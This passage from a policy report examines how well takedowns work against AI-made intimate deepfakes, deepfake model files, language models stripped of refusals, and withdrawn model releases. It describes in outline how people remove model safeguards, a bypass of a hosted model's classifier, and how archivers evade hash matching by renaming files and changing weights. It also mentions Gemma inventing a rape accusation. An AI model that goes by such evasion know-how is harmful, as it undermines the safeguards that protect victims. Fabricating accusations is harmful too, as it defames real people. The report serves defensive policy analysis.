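| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
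| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A "new contributor" is anyone who had not posted in the previous two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers could count posts there but not contributors.

Over 23 weeks, the increase on Website A adds up to about 17,000 posts, more than a fifth of everything in that section during the study. The increase on 4chan adds up to about 76,000 posts, or 15% of the request board's total. Most of the 4chan posts were probably related to AI-made NCII, because 86.1% of a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on the board asked for it. Users mostly wanted altered pictures of private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

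Two of the three sections on Website B showed no significant change. Posts tagged "Fakes" kept growing much as expected, and posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below the estimate, though not by enough to rule out chance. Users choose the tags themselves and can give a post several, so some may have stopped using a tag that drew attention to what they were doing. The AI-generated tag is also an imperfect measure because it was new and covers any picture made with AI, including pictures of people who don't exist.

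### Did users move from MrDeepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the intervention mainly displaced activity from one platform to another. The timing on Website A does not fit that account well. Its AI section began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March 2025, about six weeks before the vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure could not have caused the initial divergence.

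The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the new law or reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When they moved the start of the intervention to that date, the average gap in posts rose slightly to 762.7 a week. The ratio of squared gaps rose from 79.1 to 634.9, so March fits the break in the data much better than April. This supports an earlier cause but doesn't show which one it was.

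An incident took 4chan offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote. The outage affected every board, so its effect should partly cancel out in the comparison. But people with requests to make may have returned faster than people who post other pornography, or saved up requests while the site was down. Activity took until about 19 May to return to its earlier trend. A backlog could explain some extra posts in May, but it is unlikely to explain an average of 3,294 a week through September.

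The increases are also so large that it's hard to see how displacement from MrDeepfakes could explain all of them, even if some of its former viewers started to post. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over roughly seven years, and Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Website A also gained about 2,600 new contributors over the 23 weeks, though some may be the same people returning after a break. An earlier study had counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes in total.

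Better and cheaper AI tools could account for much of it. They would increase posting in an AI section but have little effect on other genres, so the weighted average would not reflect them. Website A's AI section was below its estimate in late 2024 and above it by spring, as one would expect if it had been growing faster all along. About 72% of all posts ever made in that section date from the study period. 4chan's request board was also below its estimate before the outage and above it afterwards.

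If that explanation is right, the study may have missed a real deterrent effect, because posting might have grown even faster without the vote and the closure. The comparison sections raise another doubt, because the Act also bans sharing real NCII. If users posted fewer leaked pictures in those sections after the vote, the estimate would fall and the gap would widen, even with no change in AI-made images. The researchers assume that the Act mainly affected the sections they studied.

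Either way, people kept posting AI-made NCII on all three forums, even though this was a federal crime for most of the 23 weeks.

### Earlier closures and the people who remain

MrDeepfakes was itself a product of displacement, having opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also compare its closure with the 2018 closure of two large US sex advertising sites, around the time Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on sites outside US jurisdiction.

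Other research on bans is more encouraging. Some studies found less activity and less abusive language on the platform that imposed the ban. Others found that the banned communities carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places. Both findings can be true of the same ban, since one is about the platform and the other about the wider internet.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines people who make AI-generated NCII and discuss it on 4chan and Reddit. It draws on about 282,000 comments from 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments from Reddit, dated from June to November 2025, after MrDeepfakes had closed. Many members knew about the new laws but were not worried about being affected. When large services removed material, users shared it through less restricted file-sharing and messaging services. Experienced members also taught newcomers, and such a teacher was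 involved in 56.3% of the cases in which someone became an active creator. Former members keep that knowledge even after a site closes and its archive is gone.

### Viewers and the removal duty

Neither study counted viewers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro expect that audiences grew at least as much as posting did, but the closure of MrDeepfakes may have turned away many casual viewers while committed users carried on. MrDeepfakes was once the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, whereas Website A shows its AI section only to people with an account. Fewer viewers would help victims even if the number of images stayed the same.

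The forum data also show little about notice-and-takedown under the Act, because they end almost eight months before the 48-hour duty began. Enforcement has since gone beyond individual posters. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports the first seizures of web domains under the Act. Repeating the measurements on the same forums would show whether posting fell once the duty applied. A fall is most plausible on Website B and 4chan, which at least accept takedown requests.

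## What happened when model hubs removed deepfake models

In May 2025 the model hub Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had already saved many of the files, and by July more than 5,000 were available on another hub, Hugging Face. Journalists and researchers traced the copies, providing direct evidence of what a hub achieves by removing models that some people are determined to keep.

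### Deepfake models before the ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected data on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the hub opened in November 2022. Almost all were made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and 80% were LoRA adapters.

That is about 430 downloads per model. Some were repeat downloads, but deleting a typical model's page would still leave many private copies.

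The count depends on uploaders' tags, but a separate count was almost the same. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a "person of interest" marker in Civitai's data and found 33,804 adapters for real people by January 2025, with 16,078 different names among them.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were for making pictures of real people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted about 1,880 of these models and Hugging Face just under 200. Many were of actors or musicians, but one "Celebrity" model on Civitai was of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

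Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its own pages, but they did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could post an adapter for making pictures of a real woman as long as the sample pictures were tame. Nearly 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models also carried the tag "sexy".

Civitai enforced its rules about children more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic pictures of minors. They take this to suggest that takedowns can work when a hub searches for banned models. But they judged models by name and description, so they could have missed disguised ones.

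### Payment companies and Civitai's bans

Civitai tightened its rules in stages, mostly under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments. On 23 April 2025 it banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money with it, but did not yet ban such content.

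Losing the income can't have mattered much to most uploaders. Hawkins and colleagues put the total tips for all the "Celebrity" models at roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, so people were evidently making them for reasons other than money.

Despite the April changes, Civitai lost its card processor in May, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. From 23 May, users could no longer buy the site's currency by card. In its announcement, Civitai (2025) blamed payment companies that treat AI sites as high risk, especially those that allow adult content.

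The full ban came on 22 May. In Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the company said it would remove every model and image based on a real person, whether or not it was sexual. This included fan art of a film character if it showed the actor. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time".

Civitai cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law that week, and the EU's AI Act as reasons for the ban. But its prospective payment partners set the deadline. Civitai said the ban was a requirement for continuing talks with them and that it had to finish the change that week. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty was still a year away and probably did not cover model files.

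A second hub, Tensor.Art, followed in July 2025 by restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, which it described as a temporary step. It said that a feature for importing models from Civitai had drawn it into the controversy, and that card organisations and regulators had left it no choice (404 Media, 2025).

Within three months, payment companies had pushed two large hubs into changes that years of criticism had not produced. But they can only influence hubs that need their services, and a hub can sometimes reorganise so that their demands apply to only part of its business. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) relaunched a separate site for content without nudity, with its own card payments, and kept its main site "freedom-first".

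### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai's users had started to organise an archive earlier in May, when the hub first signalled that its rules would change, and they sped up when it announced the ban. Letting uploaders reach their files for a while longer was fair to those who had made harmless models, but it also gave archivers more time. A developer that announces a recall date in advance would run the same risk.

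In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had deleted were on Hugging Face. The reporter found them by comparing the archivers' catalogue with a spreadsheet of the deleted models, provided by Wagner and Cetinic, that listed at least 50,000. That total is plausible, since users were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month by December 2024.

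The uploaders had given the model files uninformative names, so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. Users had to consult a catalogue on a separate website to learn what each file was.

The 5,000 copies found equal a tenth of the 50,000 deleted models, but more may have survived, because the reporter searched only one hub, through one catalogue, while archivers were still uploading.

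The ban did make the surviving models harder to find. Anyone could previously browse Civitai by tag and look at sample pictures, but after the ban people had to know that the archive existed. That probably put off some casual users, as the closure of MrDeepfakes may have done, but nobody has published download figures for the copies, so it is unclear how many.

### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions, and the models were still up more than a week after the report. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, and one for sexual images of an actress as a teenager. The reporter sent Hugging Face the addresses of every model in the article. By 24 July, the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the users who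 had uploaded the most.

The company said it was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked the journalist to report any such content. It did not answer when asked whether it was looking for the models itself.

A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that some or all of the earlier uploaders' content was gone, including the model of the teenage actress. But most of the accounts appeared to remain, and the hub still hosted many similar tools. One user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of the US Congress.

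Some of this hesitation may come from unclear rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause in Hugging Face's policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly every model they found. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but no explicit ban on models of real people. On that reading, when an adapter has no description or sample pictures, a moderator has little evidence that it breaks the rules.

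But Hugging Face has applied a consent rule to models before. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said impersonation without consent broke the hub's terms.

Political pressure increased in July 2026, after *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that only 3% of the image-editing tools it audited on Hugging Face showed any sign of checking their output. People can use these tools without downloading a model. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's commissioner for children referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service.

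In a letter published by the U.S. Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face's chief executive how many deepfake tools the company had removed and how people could notify it that someone had used a hosted model to make intimate images of them. According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if this is true for hosted tools, it is a weaker excuse for not checking stored files, because a hub can check each file once, when someone uploads it.

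### The eight-hub measurement

The 2025 reports followed particular models from one hub to another. In September 2026, *MONET* looked more broadly at image models made for harmful services. It covered eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face, Tensor.Art and an archive site that collects models from other hubs.

The researchers based their definition of harm on the rules of seven hubs (the archive site publishes none), listing 17 kinds of service that at least one hub bans or restricts. They searched the hubs for 99 keywords from those rules and found 42,906 candidate models. They then used GPT-5, an AI model, to classify each candidate by its title, tags, description and sample content. It identified 28,948 as models that turn text into pictures, and assigned 23,947 of those to at least one of the 17 kinds.

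Two experts checked a random sample of 500 classifications. About 88% of GPT-5's labels were correct, and it gave about 94% of the labels the experts thought it should have. It sometimes mistook a warning for an advertisement. In one case, an uploader had asked people not to use a model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 classified the model as a tool for political misinformation.

The researchers counted each version of a model separately, and counted copies on different hubs separately too.

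| Hub | Entries in the sample | Entries labelled as copies from another hub |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | None |
| Archive site | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| Tensor.Art | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | None |
| Four other hubs | 3,549 | 1,137 |
| Total | 23,947 | 9,760 |

The last row gives the study's headline figure, that 40.76% of the models in the sample were mirrored copies. This differs from the chance that a harmful model gets copied. If a hub has ten models and an archive copies four of them, the sample contains 14 entries. The four copies make up 29% of the sample, although 40% of the originals have been copied.

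The figure also depends heavily on the archive site, where every entry is a copy by definition. On the other seven hubs, only 1,442 of 15,629 entries, or 9%, were labeled as coming from elsewhere. The true share could be higher because people who re-upload a model often don't say so, and the archivers who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face did not.

Uploaders also spread their models by linking to copies on other hubs. About 9% of all entries had such a link in their description, so a user who found one page deleted might already know where else to look.

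### Few of the models showed real people

Only 935 of the 23,947 entries (3.9%) were for making pictures of real people. The largest group, with 17,499 entries, was for sexualised poses and camera angles, mostly without reference to anyone real. Protected characters or other intellectual property were copied in 9,065 entries. An entry could belong to several groups.

Many of these models are legal, and some of the hubs allow them. All seven hubs with published rules restrict deepfakes of real people, but only three restrict sexualised poses. The measurement is therefore good evidence of how image models spread between hubs, but weaker evidence about deepfake models.

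The earlier count of 34,439 deepfake models and the later count of 935 are also not directly comparable. Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's tags to list every model of one type, while the later researchers used keyword searches, which missed any model that avoided the keywords. GPT-5 also tended to miss real people when an uploader had disguised their names. Some of the difference probably does reflect Civitai's ban, since the later data run to May 2026, a year after it.

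### The surge on 24 April 2025

More of the models in the sample date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive site held 61.87% of that month's models, and 78.91% of those arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its first set of new rules.

The percentages imply a minimum size for the surge. Civitai gained 451 models in April, which were among the 38.13% of the month's new models that were not on the archive site. The month's total was therefore at least 1,183, of which at least 732 were on the archive site and at least 577 arrived there on 24 April.

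*MONET* suggests that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform, and the timing does point to the rules. But this was probably not the mass migration the paper describes. Hundreds of developers are unlikely to have moved their work independently on the same day, and a bulk import by a few archivers would explain the pattern better. Developers also kept using Civitai, where 451 new models appeared in April and 446 in May.

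If that is right, a few people with the right software had copied hundreds of models a month before Civitai banned likenesses of real people. They did not need to know which models Civitai would ban next.

### Why 12% is not a survival rate

Of the 8,318 entries on the archive site, 997 (11.99%) were for models that Civitai had already removed, and people could still get them through the archive. That percentage is a share of the archive's entries. It doesn't show what share of the models Civitai removed are still available, because removed models that nobody archived aren't counted.

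Two invented hubs show how much this matters.

| | Hub X | Hub Y |
|---|---|---|
| Models the hub removed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed models still in the archive | 900 | 900 |
| All models in the archive | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Removed models as a share of the archive | 12% | 12% |
| Share of removed models that survive in the archive | 90% | 9% |

Hub X's removals have almost no effect on what people can get, while Hub Y's work quite well. Both produce the same 12%.

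To calculate a survival rate for Civitai, researchers would need to list everything it removed and look for each item elsewhere. Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet is close to such a list for models of real people. Dividing 997 by the spreadsheet's 50,000 entries would be wrong, because the 997 include many other kinds of model and come from a keyword search that missed an unknown number.

The 12% is a share of the whole archive, including entries that don't list Civitai as a source. All 997 removed models came from Civitai, and 5,728 entries list it as a source, so about 17% of the Civitai entries were no longer on the original hub. That percentage would rise if Civitai removed more of these models, even if nobody archived anything new.

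Removal from the original hub did not end public access in at least 997 cases. For a model that could cause serious harm, even one working copy may be too many.

### A few hundred accounts held the files

The archive site is mainly a catalogue, and many of the files it links to are on other hubs, including Hugging Face. *MONET* traced the Hugging Face links in 2,099 archive entries to 3,820 different files. Only 424 accounts had uploaded these files, which were spread across 942 repositories (the folders in which users publish files).

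Most of these repositories would be hard for a casual visitor to recognise. Of the 942, 62% had no description and another 18% had an empty one. Only 12% carried Hugging Face's label for adult material. The hub relies heavily on users to report bad content, but users rarely report a file when they can't tell what it does, and the person shown in the pictures is even less likely to find it.

On the other hand, 424 accounts is a manageable number. At an hour per repository, six moderators could review all 942 in about a month. They wouldn't need to guess what the files did, because the archivers had to explain that in their catalogue to make the collection usable. The catalogue also gives the hub most of the information it needs to find the files.

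Suspending an account would also do more than deleting one file at a time. In 2025, Hugging Face took the less effective measure, removing individual models but leaving their uploaders' accounts open. Deepfake model makers were also concentrated, though less so. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models they counted, but half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

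A hub would have some difficulty acting against the large repositories. Many repositories hold a mixture of files, and a third have more than 100. In one, the researchers identified 365 harmful-service models among 9,982 files. Deleting the whole repository would remove more than 9,600 other files, some of them probably harmless. Another repository contained a set of files with the same names, so deleting only one of the two repositories would have achieved little.

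Hugging Face files also make up only a quarter of the archive's entries, and some of those have copies elsewhere. If the hub closed the accounts, archivers could open new ones or find another host. They would have to upload everything again, though, and few services store thousands of large files for free.

### Sharing hashes between hubs

*MONET* recommends that hubs share identifiers or hashes of models that broke their rules, track where copies came from, and alert each other when they remove a model. This would work roughly the way StopNCII does for photographs.

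Most of the technical parts already exist. Civitai identifies its models by their SHA-256 hashes, and Hugging Face already checks file hashes for malware. 404 Media's investigation was in effect a small trial of the idea, in which one reporter with a list of deleted models found more than 5,000 copies on another hub. If Civitai had sent Hugging Face the same list in May 2025, Hugging Face could have blocked every unaltered copy when someone tried to upload it.

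A shared list of hashes might have worked particularly well at that moment because archivers want faithful copies, and the archive's catalogue identifies models by their original hashes. Once hubs started blocking those hashes, archivers would have a reason to change the files, and changing one weight would be enough to avoid a match. The first use of a shared list would therefore probably catch far more than later ones, unless hubs added weight fingerprints that could recognise altered copies.

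Hashes also wouldn't stop people from training replacements. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, training a new adapter takes about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. If an adapter of a famous actress were blocked, someone would soon make another. A shared list of hashes could still protect a less famous woman if her former partner had uploaded the only adapter of her and didn't train another.

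Hubs would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. If Tensor.Art blocked everything that the strictest hub removed, it would delete models that its own rules allow. A sensible place to start is the small group of services that all seven hubs already restrict, including deepfakes of real people. Each hash would need a label giving the reason for removal, so that a hub could ignore reasons that its own rules don't cover.

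A wrong label would do more damage on a shared list than on one hub, because it could remove a model from several sites at once. If hubs added GPT-5's classifications to the list unchecked, about one label in eight would be wrong. A person should check each entry first, and uploaders should be able to object. Hubs would need to keep the list private, since it would identify the files that some people are looking for.

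The archive site is unlikely to join a shared list, since it publishes no content policy and no procedure for requesting removal. But many of the files in its catalogue are stored on hubs that do have rules, so a shared list could reduce what the archive offers without its cooperation. This is not possible with a pornography site that keeps its pictures on its own servers.

### Language models without safeguards

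Hugging Face faces a similar problem with text models altered to no longer refuse dangerous requests. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still had several other models on the hub that lacked safeguards, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other users were still offering models for attacks, and one group claimed to have tested its model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the rest.

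Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. A model that never refuses can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it to. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply produces "an answering machine". Security researchers also have legitimate uses for a model that will discuss attacks. The rule is much easier to apply to an uploader who advertises a model for crime than to one who publishes the same weights without comment.

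The possible harm is considerable. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

Removing the modified versions would not take away these abilities, because the original model would still be available for people to modify again. Research from 2024 showed that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses requests, so removing the safeguards takes far less work than training a model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone. Taking down a ready-made deepfake adapter likewise mainly stops people who would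 not have made their own.

A shared hash list would be harder to set up for models with their safeguards removed, because hubs would first have to decide whether removing safeguards is itself a reason for a ban. These models are easy to find for now, since uploaders advertise the missing safeguards in the title. If Hugging Face started deleting every model with such a title, uploaders could choose blander titles, as the people who saved Civitai's deepfake models did.

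## Attempts to withdraw a model after release

A developer can withdraw its own model in a few hours if nobody else has ever had the weights. Once other people have them, knowing exactly which model it is looking for helps the developer little.

### Claude Fable 5, a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees.

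A software developer ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m. and the first error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026). The withdrawal took four hours and 38 minutes for that customer.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

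Anthropic could also bring the models back selectively. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the old ones that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which worried the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The classifier works because every request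 passes through systems that Anthropic controls, whereas someone with their own copy of the weights could run the model without it.

Switching off Fable 5 did not remove the ability that had worried the government. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if the tests are right, no such order could have withdrawn some of the alternatives.

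A hosted model can be withdrawn, but someone still has to decide to withdraw it. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted government requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

### Withdrawing downloadable models

The table lists four attempts to withdraw downloadable models. It also lists Gemma, whose developer ended access through a website but left the weights available.

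| Model | Who acted and when | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta, from about a week after the leak in March 2023 | Copyright notices to hosts | Torrents and private copies |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft, hours after release in April 2024 | Deleted its own pages | Re-uploads and a commercial service |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, almost two years after release, in August 2024 | Deleted its own page | Copies on two hubs and hundreds of derivatives |
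| VibeVoice | Microsoft, ten days after release, in September 2025 | Deleted the largest model and the code | Backups of both |
| Gemma | Google, in November 2025 | Removed it from one website | The weights and Google's own programming interface |

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone leaked the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to the news article *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Meta started sending takedown requests.

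One of these, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), had an unusually wide effect. It identified a single GitHub repository, but GitHub applied it to 403. The others were forks, which are users' copies of a repository that GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub applies a notice to the whole group of linked repositories if there are more than 100 and the sender alleges that all or most of the forks infringe the same copyright. By contrast, when the Michigan researchers reported a picture on X, a second post of it by the same account stayed up.

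GitHub could remove so many copies without recognising the files because it had recorded which repository each one came from. This works only for copies that users make with the site's own tools, so it would have missed a copy of LLaMA that someone uploaded separately. The figure of 403 is also a poor measure of how many copies of the weights were removed. Many of those repositories probably held code for downloading the weights and not the weights themselves, since the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, far too much for an ordinary code repository.

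Meta's legal claim was also open to challenge. One person posted on GitHub asking for a draft counter-notice, on the basis that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. The objection is serious because copyright usually protects what people create, and an automated process calculates a model's weights. But a host that receives a notice has little reason to settle the question before deleting the files.

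In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak, complaining that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). A month later Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### WizardLM-2

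Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster. Its researchers had made the model by fine-tuning one from the French company Mistral. They published it in April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output and were completing it.

By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 8x22B, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was already offering it. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI then published its own toxicity results.

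Few developers will discover a problem faster than Microsoft did, yet people had still saved copies of the model within a few hours. But Microsoft had shown only that nobody had run the test, not that the model was dangerous. People who saved a copy may have thought that a good model was being withdrawn over a paperwork error. A warning that the model could help someone make a weapon might have discouraged some of them, although it would have attracted others.

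### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, almost two years after releasing it. Researchers at Stanford had found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, the collection of image links that the model's developers used to train it. They also called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for making explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION's organisers took the collection down and released a cleaned version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

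The people who had pressed for the model's removal counted this as a success. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), which some of them wrote, suggests that Runway acted because of their questions. The timing supports this, but Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. Unlike a car recall notice, which has to name the defect, that explanation gave existing users no reason to delete their copies or stop building on them.

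In the month before the deletion, people and automated systems had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times. It was still on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Another copy appeared on Hugging Face itself by 7 September, nine days after Runway deleted the original. Its uploader labelled it as a deprecated model. In November 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. That figure normally covers the past month, and if it did here, the copy was getting about 40% of the original's earlier monthly downloads more than a year after the deletion. The withdrawal may have caused part of the fall, but newer image models had also come out in the meantime. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's researchers still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for their study of adapters.

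Hugging Face could easily have blocked the copy, since it knew which model Runway had deleted and the new page named that model. But Runway's decision to stop distributing the model did not oblige Hugging Face to ban it.

An earlier dispute over the same model shows that it can be unclear who has the authority to withdraw a model. Runway had published version 1.5, but Stability AI had paid for the computing power. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal legal request, but Stability AI reversed its position and the model stayed up. A safety recall could run into the same problem if several companies had helped make a model and only one wanted to withdraw it.

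### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long recordings of realistic speech. Ten days later, it deleted the largest version, with 7 billion weights, from Hugging Face and took down the code on GitHub. In a notice on the project's page, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe the misuse or ask anyone to delete copies they had downloaded.

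A user had already saved both the code and the weights. According to a notice on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing Python software, the backup of the code was about two days old when Microsoft deleted the original. Microsoft at first wrote that it would keep the project closed until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", but it could never have been confident of that for copies on other people's machines. By 6 September someone had published unofficial code for fine-tuning the model.

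The backups were probably legal, because Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. Microsoft therefore could not claim, as Meta could with LLaMA, that the people sharing the model had no permission. Hugging Face still hosts a copy of the withdrawn version.

### Gemma

Google responded more narrowly to a complaint about its open-weight Gemma models, removing them from AI Studio, a website where developers could try them. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, invented an accusation and links to news articles about it. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* reports Google's explanation that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma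 through Google's programming interface.

Senator Marsha Blackburn objected in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) that Google had not contained Gemma, because developers had already exported the weights to hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that figure almost certainly counts downloads rather than people.

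She was right about containment, but Google's response may still have been appropriate to the harm. A false answer does most damage when a member of the public believes it, and that could easily happen on AI Studio. People who install the weights at home are more likely to know that a small model makes things up. Removing only the easiest means of access would be a much poorer response to a model that could help a few determined people carry out an attack.

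### Why private copies defeat deletion

After a developer deletes its page, a single owner who shares the file can start distribution again. If n people have a copy and each has an independent chance p of sharing it publicly, the chance that at least one of them will is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose only one owner in a thousand would share the file. If an adapter has 430 owners, about the average number of downloads for a celebrity model on Civitai, the probability that at least one would share it is 35%. Before Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn from Hugging Face, users were downloading it there more than 8,000 times an hour. If each download went to a different person, the probability would exceed 99.9% after an hour. Many downloads are repeats, but even if only one in ten went to a new person, the probability would pass 99% within about six hours.

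A developer that acts early can therefore sometimes withdraw an obscure model successfully. The formula overestimates the chance of success when people expect a model to disappear, because some of them will download it to share it.

Torrents make sharing easier because nobody has to store the file for everyone else. BitTorrent divides a file into pieces and computes a hash for each. A user's computer downloads different pieces from several computers that hold the file, checks them against the hashes, and then normally offers them to others. Deleting a page that lists the torrent makes the torrent harder to find, but the computers that already have the file can keep exchanging it. To stop them, a developer would have to identify their owners one at a time, often in different countries.

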